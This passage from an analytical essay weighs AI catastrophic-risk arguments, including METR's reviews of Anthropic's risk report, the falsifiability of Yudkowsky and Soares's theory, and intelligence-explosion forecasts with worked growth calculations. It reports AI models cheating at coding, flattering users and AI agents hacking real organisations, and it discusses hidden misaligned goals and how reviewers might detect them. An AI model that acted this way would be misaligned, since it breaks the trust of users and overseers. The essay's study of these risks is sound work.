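There has been some correction. The AI Security Institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. OpenAI said in August that it would slow its development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems. A week earlier, X-Risk Daily had reported that OpenAI was pausing parts of the development of a model called Astra because of the model's progress in coding and cybersecurity. Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and used Claude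 to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, which is the kind of AI help Garfinkel had in mind. It found no further incidents as serious as the four it knew about.

These responses show that companies do react to accidents, which is more than some pessimists expected. But taking away a model's internet access doesn't change what the model is inclined to do, and it is much harder to tell whether a developer has changed that.

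METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is the best evidence on that question. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

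The reason for a low risk rating matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be capable of causing one (1 percent), inclined to do so (20 percent) and able to get past the safeguards (50 percent). The risk is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1 percent. Capability is the factor that companies are spending enormous sums to increase. If it rises to 50 percent and the other two stay the same, the risk becomes 5 percent. To keep the risk at 0.1 percent, developers would have to cut the combined probability of the other two fiftyfold.

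The review was fairly lightweight. METR's researchers relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. METR had much better access when it reviewed a different part of the report, and it reached a similar mixture of agreement and worry. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

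Anthropic's case depends partly on the continuity that Garfinkel was counting on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. It also lists as a limitation the possibility that capabilities and inclinations "might change suddenly with scale". A company can rely on experience with earlier models only to the extent that it can discount such a sudden change.

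Correction also depends on ordinary competence. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could use. No AI was hiding this. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, thinks the company has avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he blames competition for making every leading company spend too little on safety.

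None of this shows that correction has failed. The July models did not cause a catastrophe, and METR thinks they were unlikely to. But the half of Garfinkel's prediction that mattered most for safety remains untested, because nobody has yet had to rely on alignment alone to restrain a model that could cause a catastrophe.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of avoiding any test of their theory. They argue that a theory about today's training methods should predict something about today's models, and that one that makes predictions only about superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable". Millions of people use AI every day in situations its developers never anticipated, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

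Yudkowsky and Soares think this friendliness is weak evidence, because companies trained the models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning could explain away anyone's good behaviour. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but the idea is silly without specific evidence.

The cookie example is less decisive than it sounds. People dismiss the poisoning theory because they have long experience of colleagues, almost none of whom poison anyone even when they could get away with it. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that could get away with a takeover. Barnett and colleagues make a stronger argument about the evidence Yudkowsky and Soares offer, which includes models cheating at coding, flattering users and, in one case, praising Hitler. These are all recognisably human failings, so they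 do little to support a theory of alien drives.

The simplest reply from defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares is that a claim can be hard to test and still be true. That is correct, but it doesn't justify great confidence, and near-certainty about a claim that is hard to check ought to make people suspicious.

A better reply is that evidence can only decide between theories that predict different things. Like Bensinger's general, a weak AI would behave well whether it was friendly or biding its time. If good behaviour can't refute the theory that the AI is biding its time, it can't confirm that the AI is friendly either, so people who trust today's models are also relying on an untested theory. A critic objected that this stretches the word "theory". Someone who says the sky is green, or that it isn't, risks being wrong, but someone who says it could be either does not. The charge against Yudkowsky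 is that his theory likewise allows either outcome.

That is mostly fair, since he rarely makes predictions about the years before superintelligence. The olympiad forecast was an exception, and he did better than Christiano on it, but it was about how fast AI would learn mathematics, not about alien motives.

One reader of Barnett and colleagues objected to the demand for specifically empirical evidence, because arguments can count as evidence too. For example, an engineer can show on paper that a bridge will collapse. But she can do so because engineers have tested her theory of materials on thousands of bridges, and Yudkowsky's theory of how training produces motives has no such record of testing.

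In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues wrote in an essay that the most plausible future risks were those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and cheating. AI agents broke into real organisations in 2026, so by the essay's own standard, serious unauthorised hacking is now one of those risks. The essay's central point still holds, because an agent that breaks rules to finish its task resembles an overkeen employee at least as much as an alien. But if both theories can explain the same incidents this easily, neither made very specific predictions.

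### What could count against the gradual argument by 2030?

Gradualists have proposed tests of their claims about speed. Christiano's prediction of a slow takeoff would fail if world output doubled in one year without first doubling over four years. The world economy still grows at about 3 percent a year, so little time is left this decade for the four-year doubling to come first. For his prediction to hold if output doubles during 2030, output would have to grow by about 25 percent in each of the three years before. If AI transforms the economy by 2030 and growth in those years is ordinary, he will have been wrong.

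Garfinkel made a similar point in the 2020 interview, saying that if human labour had become irrelevant ten years later, something "pretty jumpy" must have happened. He also thought that if the pace of change became radically faster, there was less than a 5 percent chance that the shift would take two years or less. He had in mind a change as large as the one since before the industrial revolution, so a doubling in the pace of AI progress within about a year doesn't refute his estimate, though several more doublings by 2030 might.

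These tests concern how quickly AI arrives. The gradual argument could fail all of them, and the danger could still be as great as before, or greater. Its proponents have been much less specific about the danger itself. Carlsmith's probabilities run to 2070, so an uneventful 2030 would barely change them. Christiano put no date on either of his routes to failure. In the route about measurement, people might never agree that anything had gone wrong, which makes it very hard to refute.

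METR's review suggests a test they could adopt. By 2030, outside reviewers with full access might judge that a model could cause a catastrophe but still rate the risk as low because they can show that it isn't inclined to. If that held for several generations of models, it would be strong evidence against Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. He gave that premise a 40 percent probability. Cutting it to 10 percent would lower his total from about 5 percent to 1.3 percent.

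Carlsmith and Christiano would reasonably ask how the reviewers knew the model wasn't hiding something. So the reviewers would first have to show that they could find hidden goals that other researchers had deliberately planted in models. If they kept finding the planted goals and kept finding nothing in ordinary models, it would become difficult to maintain that the problem was there but hidden.

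## The return of the intelligence explosion claim since 2025

A motte-and-bailey requires someone to return to the bold claim, and since 2025 several prominent people have been predicting an intelligence explosion. They could be making the return Shackel described, or honestly changing their minds because the evidence changed. To tell which, we need to know who had given the claim up, what reasons they gave for returning to it, whether they defend it to critics, and whether it is still the same claim.

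### What people now mean by an intelligence explosion

In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that rewrote its own thinking. The newer claim is that AI will take over more and more of the work in a company's AI research department, and that each improved AI will do that work better. This loop can run on software improvements alone, without more chips. Forecasters call it recursive self-improvement.

The best-known version comes from Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), whose scenario *AI 2027* has one ending in which companies slow down and another in which they race. Their group, the AI Futures Project, expects AI companies to be among the first to rely heavily on AI, and thinks this will drive the intelligence explosion.

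MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set a looser standard in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, the AI strategy centre where MacAskill works. He told 80,000 Hours that the standard was at least a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, the 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could speed up progress this much even if the software loop never starts, provided it can do much of the work of human researchers.

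That broadens the original meaning of the phrase. Good's explosion was a chain of machines designing better machines, whereas technology could advance ten times faster without such a chain. Freud similarly broadened "libido" when his theory ran into trouble. But MacAskill and Moorhouse state their threshold, and a century of progress in a decade is still a strong claim. Readers may mistake an argument for fast technological change for an argument for Bostrom's much faster leap to superintelligence.

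### How a smooth curve can explode

If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, whether the software loop speeds up or dies away depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. At *r* = 1.2, for instance, a company that doubles its cumulative research makes its software 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as efficient.

1. To double its software's efficiency, the company must multiply its cumulative research by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before.
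2. The AI doing the research is now twice as efficient, so research goes twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes six months (an invented figure), the results look like this:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
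|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 44 months | 148 months |
| 1 | The same | 30 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 24 months | 38 months |

At *r* = 1.2 the doublings keep getting shorter, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after 6/(1 − 0.891), or about 55 months. Physical limits would stop the growth well before then. The curve has no jumps, so someone can believe both that progress will be continuous and that it will explode.

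This is the feedback loop Yudkowsky described in 2008, with a number, *r*, that researchers can try to estimate. In the equation *dy/dt = my^p*, the exponent *p* is 2 − 1/*r*, so *r* = 1 is the balance point between fizzling and exploding. He thought an AI was very unlikely to land in the narrow range between the two. In the table, that range looks fairly wide, because any *r* from 0.8 to 1.2 puts the first five doublings between two and four years. The starting pace matters more, since five doublings would take between four and seven days if the first took a day.

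Early on, it would also be hard to tell which curve we were on. After a first doubling of six months, the second takes 5.3 months at *r* = 1.2 and 7.1 months at *r* = 0.8. A one-month error in measuring either doubling would hide much of the difference.

A smooth explosion restores only part of Bostrom's argument. Near the start, a company with a three-month lead has software about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. After ten doublings at *r* = 1.2, the same lead makes its software about 2.6 times as efficient. This advantage is larger, but still far below the 10,000-fold increase that the reading group on Bostrom's book thought a small team would need to outcompete the world.

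### Evidence from inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed several ways to track AI development, including the share of the company's AI research that AI performs. It says the public needs this information as the world considers slowing AI development. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

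*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated each one.

An AI company's model was therefore grading its own contribution. The jump from 1 to 26 percent may also exaggerate the change, because a task counts only once AI's share of it reaches a threshold. Suppose AI must do 80 percent of a task to "lead" it, and it does 75 percent of the work on a quarter of all tasks. If its share of every task rises by five points, the proportion of tasks it leads rises by 25 points.

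METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before is better evidence, because METR's staff were outsiders who spent eleven weeks at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the acceleration, and reports that other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

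Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's estimates implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. That put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They reached similar dates in several ways:

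| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their own forecasting model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its judgement about what to try | July to September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much work AI leads | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain the loop | Some time in 2027 |
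| Extending the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the methods rely heavily on data about one company. If Anthropic's progress turns out to be unusual, or if METR misjudged it, several of these dates will change together.

The result also surprised the forecasters. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. If a report like METR's is ten times as likely when the speed-up is real as when it isn't, Bayes' rule raises a 4 percent probability to about 29 percent. The report would have to be 24 times as likely before the probability reached 50 percent.

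They had reasons to distrust the 4 percent, though. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had already admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that using METR's time horizons to forecast automated coding had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knew what time horizon would be long enough. Not everyone was surprised. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report. He found it odd that so many people had discounted what the companies were already telling them.

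One reason to discount it is that a company raising money benefits if investors believe its product is improving faster and faster. METR's access reduces this problem, but Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish. The public evidence supports a real acceleration, probably with a large contribution from AI, but it isn't enough to determine whether *r* is above or below 1.

### Will a shortage of chips stop the loop?

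The calculation above left out the chips that AI researchers need to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important. Research output is then proportional to the square root of each. If a company doubles its research labour without buying more chips, output rises by only 41 percent.

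Each doubling of software efficiency would now take 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last. At *r* = 1.2 the factor is 1.26, so the loop slows down instead of exploding. It would speed up only if *r* were above 2.

But better software may also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so that the same chips can run more experiments. If that compute fell as fast as AI labour improved, the threshold would go back to 1. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If they have to test an idea in a training run nearly as big as the real one, extra AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips.

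Cotra draws a more alarming conclusion from the same model. If progress has doubled despite limited chips, AI must be making researchers far more than twice as productive. Part of AI's progress comes from buying more computing power, so doubling the total pace means speeding up software work by perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. She uses a range of 2 to 3 and squares it, because the model counts only the square root of labour, which gives a productivity gain of 4 to 9 times. She then raises the estimate to roughly 10 times because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

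We can check her reasoning with the growth factors from Genewein and colleagues, who estimate that computing power grows 3.75-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold. On those figures, doubling the total pace requires software progress to be 3.2 times faster, and squaring that gives about 10, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. But if the true overall speed-up is 1.3, the lowest figure METR said would not surprise it, the same steps give less than 3.

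Cotra notes that her figure of 10 fits well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about 12. The agreement is weak support for her figure. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, it found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

Besides chips, the parts of research that AI speeds up least could be a bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which implies that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. If a ten-day project consists of eight days of coding and two of review, and AI makes the coding 20 times faster, the project still takes 2.4 days.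 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly says that OpenAI didn't expect overall progress to keep pace with its researchers' output of code and experiments, even though it had by then reached its goal of an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

According to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's report, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning on the objection that matters most to the software loop.

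### Kapoor and Narayanan's objections

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected fast takeoff in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expected AI to change the economy over decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products and people have to learn to use them. Caution slows adoption further in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous. They thought the argument would hold even if AI research sped up without limit.

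They also doubted that more research would bring proportionally more progress. They cited Johan Chu and James Evans's study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that publish more papers. A million AI researchers who all favored the same idea might not make much progress.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that cautious hospitals don't determine how fast AI develops. The people who build AI are good at using it and face little regulation, so little stops them from using each new model to help build the next. That seems right about the explosion itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger against MacAskill and Moorhouse's idea of a century of progress in a decade, which would require factories, laboratories and regulators to keep up. It is less reassuring about a misaligned AI that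 could cause a disaster before most of the economy had started using it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's role in research to grow gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement began. The AI Futures Project answered, "We agree; there are no discontinuities in our model," though near the start of the same reply it had predicted "a profound jump in capabilities". The group didn't withdraw anything when it agreed, because it went on to say that its curves were continuous and would "just grow very very fast". But the word "jump" was careless, and a suspicious reader might see a small motte-and-bailey in the reply.

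By November 2026 the sceptics had shifted their emphasis. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and say they take recursive self-improvement seriously. They now object that most tests of it use tasks with easily checked answers, and they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

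This is a good objection to extending Anthropic's 26 percent in a straight line. The tasks AI leads today may be the easy ones, and the rest may take much longer. But a company needs better models, not publishable papers, and it can measure many improvements to a model directly. It's unclear how much of AI research can be measured this way. OpenAI says that its people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. If those decisions are hard to automate, they could become the bottleneck, as code review did. If AI can learn to make them from the results of thousands of experiments, the difficulty of the remaining tasks will not protect us from an intelligence explosion for long.

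### Who came back, and why?

Most of the people who now predict an explosion had never disowned the idea. Davidson and Alexander had already described takeoffs that were continuous but quick, and Kokotajlo had argued that even a soft takeoff could let one project dominate the world. Even Christiano, the best-known gradualist, expected very rapid progress after human-level AI. All of them had dropped, doubted or never relied on the sudden jump, but that didn't mean giving up the feedback loop.

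MacAskill is the clear case of someone who rejected the claim and later returned to it. He did so openly, citing better AI models, rising investment and the forecasting record of people he had disagreed with. Yudkowsky, who made the claim famous, moved the other way and hardly uses it in his 2025 book. That would be odd if the movement had only been holding the claim back until critics went away, since he is its most famous proponent.

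The AI Futures Project's dates also moved in both directions. In November 2025, more than seven months after publishing *AI 2027*, its authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year but that their median forecasts were somewhat later. These are consistent, because a forecast with a long tail of late dates peaks before its median. Still, the title encouraged readers to treat 2027 as the central estimate, and the note should have been there from the start.

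After that they kept publishing estimates that anyone could check. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that milestone, a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The August forecasts shortened only slightly, and the November ones changed sharply after METR's report. People who were using a modest claim as a temporary defense would have little reason to publish later dates than their title suggested, or to admit that their model had failed to predict the latest evidence.

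A weaker form of the charge fits better. METR has good evidence that AI is speeding up research at one company. Concluding from this that superintelligence will arrive within a year requires evidence about *r* and about bottlenecks, because a doubling of the pace is compatible with a loop that is about to slow down. Concluding from there that we will probably die requires evidence about misalignment, which no measure of research speed can provide. It is tempting to draw both conclusions without that evidence. Lifland and colleagues do state the premise about misalignment when they call for a pause, saying that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, but their readers may not notice that it is a separate premise.

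The new forecasts will soon be tested. Lifland and colleagues thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely by the end of 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. If companies do not slow down and no such AI appears, they could say so and revise their model again, as they did in November. If they said instead that the speed-up METR measured in 2026 had been the intelligence explosion all along, they would be reinterpreting a failed prediction as a fulfilled one, as the Jehovah's Witnesses did with the Second Coming.
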